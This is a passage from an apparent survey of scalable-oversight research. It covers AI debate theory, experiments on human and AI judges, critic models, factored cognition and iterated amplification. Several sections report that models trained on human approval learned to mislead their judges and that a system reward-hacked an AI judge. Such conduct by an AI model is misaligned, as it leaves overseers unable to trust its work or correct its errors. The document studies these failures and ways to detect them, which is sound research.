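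In the argument with one false assertion among 1,048,576, the estimator can say, without contradicting itself, that the overall claim is false and that each assertion has about a one-in-a-million chance of being the false one. The prover doesn't know where the error is either, so it will almost certainly pick a true assertion. That shows the estimate was wrong by only about one in a million, so the prover gains almost nothing from having hidden the error.

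Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. The estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover if each claim splits into a few parts. The computing power it needs includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ parts, which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs the estimator from the correct answers, which nobody would have in practice, so developers would have to hope that training finds a good one.

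An estimator who can express vague doubts can also defeat a true claim. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 steps that must all be right. The estimator can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each has a 0.1% chance of being the one. The honest prover can then expose an error of only 0.1% at any step. To prevent this, the method requires arguments to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong,

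$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

however the errors in different parts are related. The 1,000-step argument has $\rho = 1{,}000$, because errors with a probability of 0.1% each can be arranged so that one always occurs. By contrast, suppose a claim is that most of 99 studies show that a drug works, and 66 of them do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, which is about a quarter of them, so $\rho$ is about 4. Long mathematical proofs are therefore unstable, while conclusions that rest on many separate studies can be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use this kind of debate for the rest.

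If the prover has only unstable arguments, it can lose even when it is right. The method rejects some true answers to avoid approving false ones, much as the strict judge in the previous section did. It also assumes that an honest prover knows the answer to every smaller claim. Its guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the method can fail on a particular one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists stability and good human input among the assumptions needed for a debate-based argument that an AI system is safe.

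The main theorem originally contained an error because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed it, and a corrected version appeared in July 2026. The method may have other problems in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report misaligned incentives in the first complete trial of the method with trained AI systems, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

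*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler method that works for the same class of problems. The opponent may either object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors or pick one part of it to examine. If the prover says that 50 of 99 papers support a claim, a single bad paper would remove the majority, so the opponent objects and wins. If the prover says that 66 do, the opponent can pick one of the 66 at random to examine. If fewer than half of the 99 papers actually support the claim, the opponent has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one that does not.

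Suppose the claim about each paper rests on a similar vote among 99 smaller claims, and there are three such levels in all. Checking everything would require checking 970,299 items. In a debate, the opponent's random choices reach a false item with probability at least $(1/4)^3$, or 1 in 64, so 300 debates would expose a false claim about 99% of the time. This guarantee holds for each question, unlike the earlier one, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

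Li and colleagues also prove that if a method treats human judgement as a black box that only returns answers, it cannot find a flaw with fewer questions to the judge, except by a constant factor. To do better, a method would need some knowledge of how people's judgements on different questions are related.

### Learning from a judge who makes mistakes

Most of this theory is about debaters who already know how to win, but during training they have to learn this from the judge's verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this learning process. In its model, questions arrive one at a time. The debaters propose an answer, exchange arguments and hear the judge's verdict, but nobody tells them the correct answer. For each learning problem, the paper defines a number $d$, the debate learning dimension. It is the smallest limit on wrong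 proposed answers that cooperating debaters can guarantee if they use a fixed strategy and the judge always follows the same valid rule.

One of their proofs shows how faulty verdicts can cause many more mistakes. Suppose the same yes-or-no question keeps coming up. If the answer is yes, one of 40 possible arguments is decisive, and the judge says yes only after hearing it. If the answer is no, none of the 40 is decisive. Each debate has room for two arguments, so the debaters can try all 40 in 20 debates. If they alternate between proposing yes and no until then, they make 10 mistakes. No fixed strategy can guarantee fewer, so $d = 10$.

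Now suppose the judge gives $k = 5$ faulty verdicts by overlooking the decisive argument the first five times it comes up. The debaters must try each argument six times to be sure, which takes 120 debates and can lead to 60 mistakes. Lechner and colleagues prove that in problems like this, $k$ faulty verdicts can force every learner to make on the order of $dk$ mistakes, here about 50. They also give a strategy whose average number of mistakes is never much higher than this. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer label after each guess, $k$ wrong labels lead to only slightly more than $k$ mistakes when $k$ is large.

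The proof assumes that the judge's wrong verdicts fall where they do the most harm. Occasional random mistakes would rarely all fall on the decisive argument, but a judge who always overlooks one kind of argument could make this pattern of errors.

Lechner and colleagues also give an example in which cooperating debaters learn and opposed ones may not. The judge reveals the answer to one question whatever the debaters say. If that question keeps coming up, cooperating debaters get it wrong at most once, but opposed debaters who prepare only for the worst possible series of questions may get it wrong half the time forever. Learning the answer would not improve the proposer's worst-case result, because it might lose half its debates on other questions anyway. But a proposer who remembered the answer would do just as well in the worst case and would learn, so the example shows only that opposition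 doesn't guarantee learning, not that it prevents it.

Training experiments with AI judges suggest that an opposing system can help the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind used mathematics tasks to which they knew the answers. When they trained one system to satisfy an AI judge, the judge's scores kept rising while the system's accuracy rose briefly and then fell. With debate training, accuracy could rise along with the scores. Training both sides may not be necessary, however. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, optimising the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as optimising both.

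Lechner and colleagues also think AI systems' advantage over people may lie more in knowing facts about the world that people have not learned than in having more computing power, which is the advantage the PSPACE result assumes. Their example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. They think it probably succeeds because it has learned patterns in the proteins that occur in nature, rather than because it can solve the hardest cases of the general problem.

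Debate is less suited to knowledge that experts can't fully explain. Barnes and Christiano note that experts can often be 90% confident for good reason without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step. For example, a radiologist who has seen thousands of scans might recognise a rare tumour without being able to explain exactly how. Debating each feature of the scan might not show the patient why the radiologist is right, but the patient could ask how often the radiologist's earlier diagnoses were correct.

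## Experiments on how well people judge work beyond them

Researchers give people work to judge, with or without help, and score their verdicts against the correct answers. Many of these tasks have two possible answers, so judges need to beat the 50% they would average by guessing. A judge working with an AI system also needs to score higher than the system does alone, because otherwise the judge could do as well by accepting all of its answers.

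### Judges without help

In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the right field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, though they spent over half an hour on each question on average and had unrestricted web access. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%. The question writers earned bonuses for questions that the non-experts got wrong, so ordinary expert questions are probably easier. Still, these intelligent people had very little ability to pick out the right answer, even with time and a search engine. GPT-4 scored 39% at the time, and AI systems have since overtaken the experts.

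Experts also miss many errors. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of three medical papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, and on average they found only about 2.6 to 3 of the nine errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that trials of ways to improve reviewing have had mixed results.

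If each reviewer finds 30% of the errors and their misses are independent, two reviewers together find 51% and four find 76%. Schroter's team chose the errors without training anyone to get them past reviewers. But training on human approval favours the errors that judges miss, as the section on tasks without direct checks explained.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how much worse people become at judging an AI system's work after it has had such training. The systems were trained to do well on either a score learned from human judgments or, for programming, a simple test that imitated how people check programs. In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, with an AI system's argument for one of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes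 to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The judges saw work from each system before and after training, without knowing which was which.

| Task and training signal | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
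| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance, though they had not become careless. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on each program after the system was trained (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers trained a system on true correctness instead, it misled judges far less often.

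These figures are a poor guide to how often people approve wrong answers today. The systems were small even for 2024, and the judges had to skim because they had three minutes for passages that would take about fifteen to read. With more time, judges might catch more errors, though errors made by current systems might be harder to catch.

### Help from critics and fact-checkers

The first large trials of AI critics were encouraging. In the 2022 self-critiquing study, people who saw an AI's criticisms of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, published two years later, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. For naturally occurring errors, people preferred its criticisms to human ones 63% of the time, though people may prefer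 a criticism that is wrong.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. A critic that raises more objections tends to catch more real flaws but also to report more false ones. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined which kind of help works best when people check an AI's answers. They used 1,918 single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, which careful raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. Working alone, 475 online participants were right 75.1% of the time. The majority verdict on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time.

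The AI fact-checker also estimated its own confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, while people's majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall, better than either alone.

The researchers then gave new groups different parts of the AI's work on the low-confidence sentences. Unaided people were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw the search results and quotations the AI had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. No other form of help reliably raised accuracy. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did very well when the verdict was right, but worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Those who saw only the search results and quotations did better than unaided people when the AI was right,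 and no worse when it was wrong.

A likely reason is that people could check the quotations. The software guaranteed that each one appeared on the web page, so the judge only had to decide whether the source was reliable and supported the sentence. A verdict with reasons, by contrast, encourages the judge to adopt a conclusion.

Combining the AI's confident verdicts with majority verdicts from people who had seen the quotations raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Jain and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences. On the low-confidence sentences, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. An organisation that tests its reviewers' tools only once, on beginners, could therefore keep using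 a tool that has started to make them less accurate.

### Judging the critics

Judging a criticism might be easier than judging the original work. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 32 graduates, most of them full-time data annotators. Some answered exam questions alone, some chose an answer after comparing two earlier attempts, and some also read two people's critiques of those attempts before choosing. On school mathematics questions, accuracy was 66.3% for people working alone, 82.5% for those who compared two attempts, and 90.6% for those who also read the critiques.

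The last figure reflects the work of five people: two who answered, two who wrote critiques and one who made the final choice. A majority vote among five people who answered alone was right 81.8% of the time. The critiques therefore account for about 9 points of the 24-point gain, and the rest could have come from combining five people's work. On a hard English reading test, the process with critiques beat a majority vote by about 5 points.

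The researchers also had the annotators judge work by AI systems that were better at the task than they were. On harder mathematics questions, people alone scored 43.8% and the stronger AI system scored 63.3%. People who compared two of its answers scored 68.8%, and those who also read two of its critiques scored 70.3%. Adding critiques of the critiques lowered the score to 65.6%. So the judges scored a few points higher than a system that outperformed them when they worked alone, but judging did not keep getting easier with each layer. They spent over 20 minutes on each question, about as long as they took to answer it themselves.

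### When people could do as well by agreeing

Early sandwiching results looked better than this. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues reported that people who chatted with an unreliable AI system answered hard questions better than either the people or the system could alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the system were less likely to be right. People may have done well on these questions simply by answering when they knew the answer and copying the system when they did not.

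An invented example shows how much this strategy can raise a score. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions on a four-option test, and an AI system gets 70% right both on those questions and on the rest. Alone, the person guesses on the rest and scores 47.5% on average. If they copy the system's answers on those questions instead, they score 79% on average, which is higher than either would score alone, without assessing any of the system's arguments. Once the system knows everything the person knows, the person adds nothing. A sandwiching experiment can therefore succeed because the judge and the system know different things, and that advantage shrinks as systems learn more.

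Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that participants were unlikely to know the answers to, about medicine, two kinds of law, and the invented language Lojban. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, and the AI system's first answer was right on three of the four. Participants scored 55% before talking to the system and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by always agreeing with its first answer.

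The system's first answer was wrong in 192 cases, one for each participant. People ended up with the right answer in 72 of them. In 20 of those 72, the system switched to the correct answer during the conversation and argued for it. In another 40, people noticed contradictions in its replies or pieced the answer together from them. Looking for contradictions worked against this chatbot, which dates from early 2023, but would not work against a system whose false answers are consistent.

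Half the participants read the system's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They were not reliably more accurate overall (73%, against 69% for the others), but they did better when the system was wrong. Offering a bonus made no difference.

More effort did not solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions, reading GPT-4's answer to each one and then doing about 20 minutes of online research. Half also got a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. People were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, while GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

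### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The first trials of debate with human judges found no benefit. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people write arguments for a right and a wrong answer to hard questions about a long passage. The judges had some access to the passage but not enough time to read it all. Neither the arguments nor a second round of counter-arguments made them more accurate. They did better when given short extracts from the passage, much as Jain's fact-checkers later did with quotations.

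Two later experiments used similar questions and got much better results. Julian Michael and colleagues, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), had people debate in front of a judge who could not read the passage. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing a single adviser, who argued for the right answer only half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters. Without the passage, human judges were right 60% of the time on their own and 88% of the time after a debate.

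The most important difference is probably that Parrish's judges could search the passage for evidence themselves, while judges in the later experiments knew only what the debaters told them. For Parrish's judges, reading the arguments took up time they could have spent on the passage. In the later experiments, debaters could quote the passage, and software confirmed that the quotations were real, so a debater could choose quotations selectively but could not invent one. Each debate therefore gave the judge true information that they had no other way to get, and some of the 28-point gain must come from that information alone.

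The debates also differed in length and in the skill of the debaters, and Michael's judges could ask questions. Because several things changed at once, these experiments cannot show how much each contributed. Other evidence suggests that access to information matters. Jain and colleagues showed some raters a single-turn debate, made up of two opposing AI arguments. These raters could search the web themselves, and the debate did not make them more accurate. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges who had the same information as the debaters did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly.

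### Debates about disputed facts

People often have to judge claims they already have opinions about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. In one condition, two AI systems with access to scientific sources argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the participant could question both. In the other, a single AI adviser argued for an answer the researchers had assigned at random.

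Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with the adviser. The adviser was persuasive whether or not it was right. When it argued against a judge's initial answer, 75% of the judges who had started out wrong switched to the correct answer, and 51% of those who had started out right gave it up.

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. The adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4% to about 56% among mainstream judges but raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics. For sceptics, the difference between debate and the adviser could be due to chance.

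Debate also gave people a better sense of how likely they were to be right. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing the adviser, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

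### The October 2026 trial

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and most recent of these debate trials. It analyses the judgments of 507 people recruited online. The trial used ten questions on each of ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and the printing of human organs. Each question had one true and one false statement. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned such flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for early research and lost interest after concluding that the idea was not viable.

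Each judge first stated a general belief, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. The researchers used these answers to ensure that about half the judges in each condition began with a true belief and half with a false one. Each judge then picked one of the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next, the judge read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a strong AI model from late 2025, and then chose again. Each copy defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. Nobody judged more than one debate, so practice could not affect the results.

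Other participants questioned a single adviser, the same AI model, over three rounds. The model argued for the statement the researchers had assigned it, which could be the true or the false one.

| | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Wrong judges who switched to the right answer | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
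| Right judges who switched to the wrong answer | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence before | 58.2 | 57.4 |
| Average confidence after | 67.9 | 73.4 |

The adviser changed many judges' minds, but about as often from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so they became no more accurate. Debate corrected 35% of the judges who had been wrong and misled 11% of those who had been right. The adviser raised judges' confidence by 16 points, more than debate did, so comparing the two methods by confidence would have wrongly favored the adviser.

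Judges who read debates improved by more than chance would easily explain, but they started below 50% and would have gained almost 9 points by dropping their beliefs and guessing. In this group of 92, the final score of 57.6% was not reliably above 50% or above the adviser group's final score. Other participants read a debate in the same way before joining a group discussion. Including them, 324 people read a debate, and their accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. That is clearly better than guessing, but they still picked the false statement about four times in ten.

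Debate helped judges most when they started with a false general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, compared with a rise from 61.7% to 70.2% among judges whose general belief was true. Confidence after a debate was also informative, as 74% of judges who gave a confidence of at least 75 were right. An organisation could therefore accept only confident verdicts, but this would leave many cases undecided.

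Carro and colleagues also tested whether people learned something general. They had 89 judges read a debate on one question and then answer a different question on the same topic. These judges scored 58.4%, almost the same as those who answered the debated question. But this result is compatible with guessing, so it is weak evidence that the correction carried over.

Pooling judges' verdicts helped. The researchers formed 72 groups of three after the fact from people who had read the same debate. The groups' majority verdicts were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to more confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The post-debate figures are close to the 65% expected from a majority of three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time. Discussing the debate in small groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before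 the discussion and 62.2% after it.

### How much the comparison with an adviser proves

Comparing debate with an adviser that argues for a side the researchers assigned favors debate. In ordinary use, an AI system would usually argue for its own answer. A judge who always agreed with a system that is right 90% of the time would then be more accurate than every group of human judges in these debate trials.

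According to Recchia and colleagues, Kenton's team made this fairer comparison with AI judges by letting the adviser choose its own side. Debate had no consistent advantage overall, but judges did better with it on the questions where the AI system was wrong. Recchia's own participants showed the same pattern when they read arguments for both answers. Those questions matter most for oversight, because the judge's role is to catch the system's mistakes. But if the system is rarely wrong, a method that helps only when it is wrong will hardly change the average score, so a trial needs many participants to detect the benefit.

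### Mixed results for AI judges

Developers would like AI systems to do most of the judging, because people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight AI models, most of them less capable than the debaters. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Three other commercial models barely changed. Gemma-3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

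The most plausible explanation is again that the judges started with different information. The larger models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so they had little to learn from a debate and some chance of being misled by it, whereas most people had never thought about the questions. To imitate judges with false beliefs, the researchers told the models to hold such beliefs but to change their minds if the debate gave good enough reasons. It may have been unclear to some models which instruction to follow, so those results are weak evidence of how an AI judge would correct its own mistake.

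Panels of AI judges did not solve the problem. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. When all the judges were copies of one model, judges in the minority tended to give in during discussion, and they gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones. Requiring three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion improved accuracy only in panels of seven that mixed models, from 58.3% to 64.3%. The models in these panels also had different invented personalities, so the mixture of models may not explain all of the gain.

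### Known answers and artificial gaps

Someone already knew the answer to every task, as sandwiching requires. Carro's team wrote its statements from published sources and did not have experts verify them. Participants could probably have settled many of the questions by searching for a few minutes, but the rules forbade it. Khan's judges could have read the passage if the researchers had given it to them. The researchers created these gaps in knowledge by withholding information. None of the experiments tested a judge who had all the information but lacked the concepts to understand it.

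GPQA comes closer to testing a real gap in skill, because non-experts did not close the gap even with a search engine. However, experts in the field could still answer most of the questions.

The format of the debate trials also made judging easier, because the judge knew that exactly one of the two answers was right and only had to compare them. Someone who oversees an AI system has no such guarantee. The reviewers who looked for planted errors and the students who checked programs had the harder task of judging whether a single piece of work was sound, and both groups missed many errors.

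The debaters in Carro's trial had not trained against human judges either, but followed instructions to argue for a side. A system rewarded for winning could learn which arguments people fall for, as the systems in the 2024 approval study did. A trial with human judges would need to include debaters trained this way to show whether an opponent can expose such arguments.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues, who had AI systems of different strengths oversee one another in four games. For a given gap in strength between the overseer and the system it oversaw, debate succeeded more often than the other three games, but in all four the overseer's success rate fell as the other system became stronger. Carro's team did not vary the gap for its human judges, so it is unknown how its 57.6% figure would change with a wider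 or narrower one. Evidence from practice is not yet available either, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

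## How a problem could be divided among many people

A debate settles a large question by following one line of argument, which works only if a debater knows where the error is. People could instead examine every part of the question. If the parts are small enough, people of ordinary ability might together solve or check something none of them could alone.

### Helpers who can ask for help

*Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a non-profit that ran experiments on this idea, explains it with a thought experiment. In 15 minutes with a computer, a person can look up facts and do calculations, but cannot learn enough about an unfamiliar field of physics to answer a hard question about it. Now suppose that during those 15 minutes the person can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who are just as able and motivated. Each copy also thinks for only 15 minutes, but the copies work so fast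 that their answers arrive immediately.

The helpers could have 100 helpers each as well. The number of people involved is then

$$1 + 100 + 100^2 = 10{,}101$$

Together they do about 2,525 hours of work, more than a year of full-time work for one person, though nobody works for more than 15 minutes. A third level of helpers would bring the total to just over a million people and about 250,000 hours. Because real helpers take time to answer, the two-level tree would need about 45 minutes to produce an answer if everyone on a level worked at the same time, and the full 2,525 hours if every question had to wait for the answer to the one before.

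Factored cognition is the idea that people can split a hard thinking task into small self-contained tasks and give each one to someone who does not see the whole. Christiano calls the unlimited version HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In this imagined tree, a person works briefly on a question and can pass subquestions to others like themselves, who can do the same, which is why the name contains itself. A branch ends when someone answers without passing on any subquestions. Nobody could run HCH, but researchers can use it to ask what a person could conclude with unlimited help of this kind.

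A task is self-contained if a helper can do it using only what the question includes or points to, and if other people can use the answer without seeing the helper's work. "Is the second estimate too low?" fails because the helper doesn't know which estimate it means. "Page 41 says this ten-kilometre tram line will cost £200 million to build. Is that in line with similar projects?" is self-contained because the helper can answer it without reading the other pages. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) hope that people can split a question about a hundred-page document while looking at only small parts of it, until each remaining question depends on a few isolated facts.

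### Checking a hundred-page report

Christiano and colleagues outline how to divide the task of comparing two designs for a public transport system. As an invented example, suppose a city receives a hundred-page report that recommends a tram line over extra buses, and an official has 15 minutes to decide whether the recommendation is sound. The report values the tram's benefits at £300 million and its costs at £250 million (£200 million for construction and £50 million for maintenance). The net gain is £50 million, compared with £20 million for the buses.

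Following the outline, the official asks one helper to check how useful each design would be, another to check the costs, and a third to look for risks. The helper on costs passes construction and maintenance to two more helpers. The one who receives construction asks two questions:

1. What did similar tram lines cost per kilometre? The answer is £28 million, £31 million and £34 million for three recent lines, an average of £31 million.
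2. How does this line differ from those three? The answer is that part of it would run along an old railway, which saves about £40 million.

The helpers now pass their answers back up. Ten kilometres at £31 million each is £310 million, and subtracting the saving leaves £270 million, so the report's figure is £70 million too low. The helper on costs finds nothing wrong with the maintenance figure and passes the correction to the official. If the other helpers find no errors, the tram's gain of £50 million becomes a loss of £20 million, and the official should reject the recommendation, which nobody had to read the whole report to establish.

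The official still has to decide some things that no helper can look up, such as how to weigh quieter streets against shorter journeys. Christiano and colleagues note that combining the answers requires value judgments like these.

Other checks are easier to divide. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) considers an AI system that summarizes 1,000 people's opinions, and asks how anyone could tell whether the system had invented some of the opinions in its summary. If the summary says that some participants want free buses, 100 people could each read ten of the original opinions and report whether any of them expresses that view.

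### Dividing the solving or dividing the checking

Ought first had people divide the work of solving a problem, then switched in March 2019 to having them divide the work of checking answers. If the task is to list the nouns in a sentence, the first approach has people produce a list, while the second has them decide which of two proposed lists is better.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the switch. If an expert or an AI system can already produce good answers, there is no need to rebuild that ability out of tiny tasks. Solving any interesting problem by dividing it up also took extremely large trees of tasks. Finally, a record of people solving a problem gives an AI system in training something to imitate but no measure of how good a different attempt is, whereas a method of checking can score any attempt.

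Checking is also easier to divide than solving. Someone solving a problem has to find an approach, and may need one result before knowing what to ask next. If the argument is already written out in steps, many people can check different steps at the same time.

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tried this with film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, several subclaims that supported the claim, and quotations that supported each subclaim. A second expert added quotations that counted against the subclaims. Other participants then judged one step each. Some saw a single subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was. Others saw the main claim and estimated how likely it was if all the subclaims were true. The main claim passed only if every step did.

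Trees for checking can also grow too large. Ought's remedy was to have two opposing experts agree on one branch to explore, as in a debate. In the two-level tree above, this would cut the number of people needed from 10,101 to three, but it again depends on an expert who knows where the error is.

Ought's imaginary helpers all know the same things, but real people can also divide the checking by expertise. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies this to multiple-choice questions that no single expert can answer. For example, a cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what is wrong with the patient. For each question, the method picks one option at random and asks a specialist in the relevant field only whether that option is correct.

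Suppose each question has four options and, when the specialist rules one out, the AI system has chosen that option 10% of the time. A wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the option that the specialist ruled out, so about 30% of the system's answers must be wrong. In general, if there are $K$ options and the system avoids the ruled-out option in a fraction $q$ of cases, then

$$\text{accuracy} = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

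With $K = 4$ and $q = 0.9$, this gives 70%. The specialists have measured the system's accuracy, although none of them could have answered all the questions. At this accuracy, the method needs nearly four times as many questions as grading with an answer key would need for the same precision. It also assumes that specialists are right about their own options. It estimates how many answers are wrong but doesn't identify all of them.

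### Training a model to take the helpers' places

No organisation could hire a million helpers for every question. Christiano and colleagues propose training an AI model to replace them, a method called iterated amplification. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of the model, and the model learns to imitate the group's answers. Copies of the improved model then become the helpers, and the cycle repeats.

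At first the model answers at random, so the person gets no useful help and can answer only simple questions. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones for the model. The model then learns to answer the harder questions directly. In the tram example, a model that had learned to check construction costs could do so in one step, so the official could split up a larger question, such as whether the city's whole transport plan makes sense.

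Each round in effect adds a level to the tree that the model imitates, while the person still consults only a few copies of the model. If every helper in the tree had 100 helpers, ten added levels would put $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, people on the bottom level. The splits don't have to be efficient because, according to Christiano and colleagues, a group that does only 10% better than a single copy still gives the model something to learn.

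A judge could use such a model to score work that no single person can assess. Christiano and colleagues expect developers would often turn the group's answers into a reward and train the model to maximise it. This has the same weakness as training on one person's approval, because it would reward any mistake the whole group makes.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five simple computing tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. But a program written for each task split up the problems, so, as the researchers say, the experiments do not show whether people can split up real problems. The trained model may also reach its answers in a completely different way from the tree, leaving no chain of subanswers for a person to inspect.

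The model was always somewhat less accurate than the group it imitated. The group needed several correct answers from the model to answer one harder question correctly, so small errors on easy questions could lead to more errors on hard ones.

### How errors build up

Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and each person gets their step right 99% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the whole task succeeds is

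$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Now suppose three people do each step separately and the majority answer counts. A step fails only if at least two of them are wrong, which has a probability of

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

The chance that all 100 steps succeed rises to about 97%, for three times the work.

AI systems can use voting in the same way. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs. For each move, they asked the model repeatedly, starting afresh each time, until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. Every move was correct. By their formula, a lead of four votes would give about a 99% chance of completing the puzzle even if 1% of the model's answers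 were wrong, provided the errors were independent. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested whether the model could carry out small steps reliably, not whether it could find a good way to split the problem.

Voting does not help with errors that people share. If all three people always make the same mistakes, the majority gets each step right 99% of the time, the same as one person, and the whole task still succeeds only 37% of the time. If half of each person's errors are shared by everyone and the rest are independent, three votes per step raise the success rate to 60%, and adding more voters cannot raise it above 61%. When most people get a step wrong, voting makes the result worse. If each person has a 60% chance of making the same mistake, a majority of three makes it 65% of the time.

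Meyerson and colleagues found that the model's errors clustered on certain moves. They reduced this clustering by discarding answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, since these often came from muddled reasoning. This would not catch a mistake in an answer of normal length and correct format.

Combining the votes can introduce errors too. Evans and Schulman (2003) cite the mathematician John von Neumann's result that majority votes of three cannot make a circuit reliable if the parts that combine the votes fail at least one time in six. A computer can count yes-or-no votes almost perfectly, but if the answers are paragraphs, someone has to decide which ones agree. If that person picks the wrong answer 1% of the time, the chance of completing all 100 steps falls from 97% to about 36%, slightly worse than with no voting.

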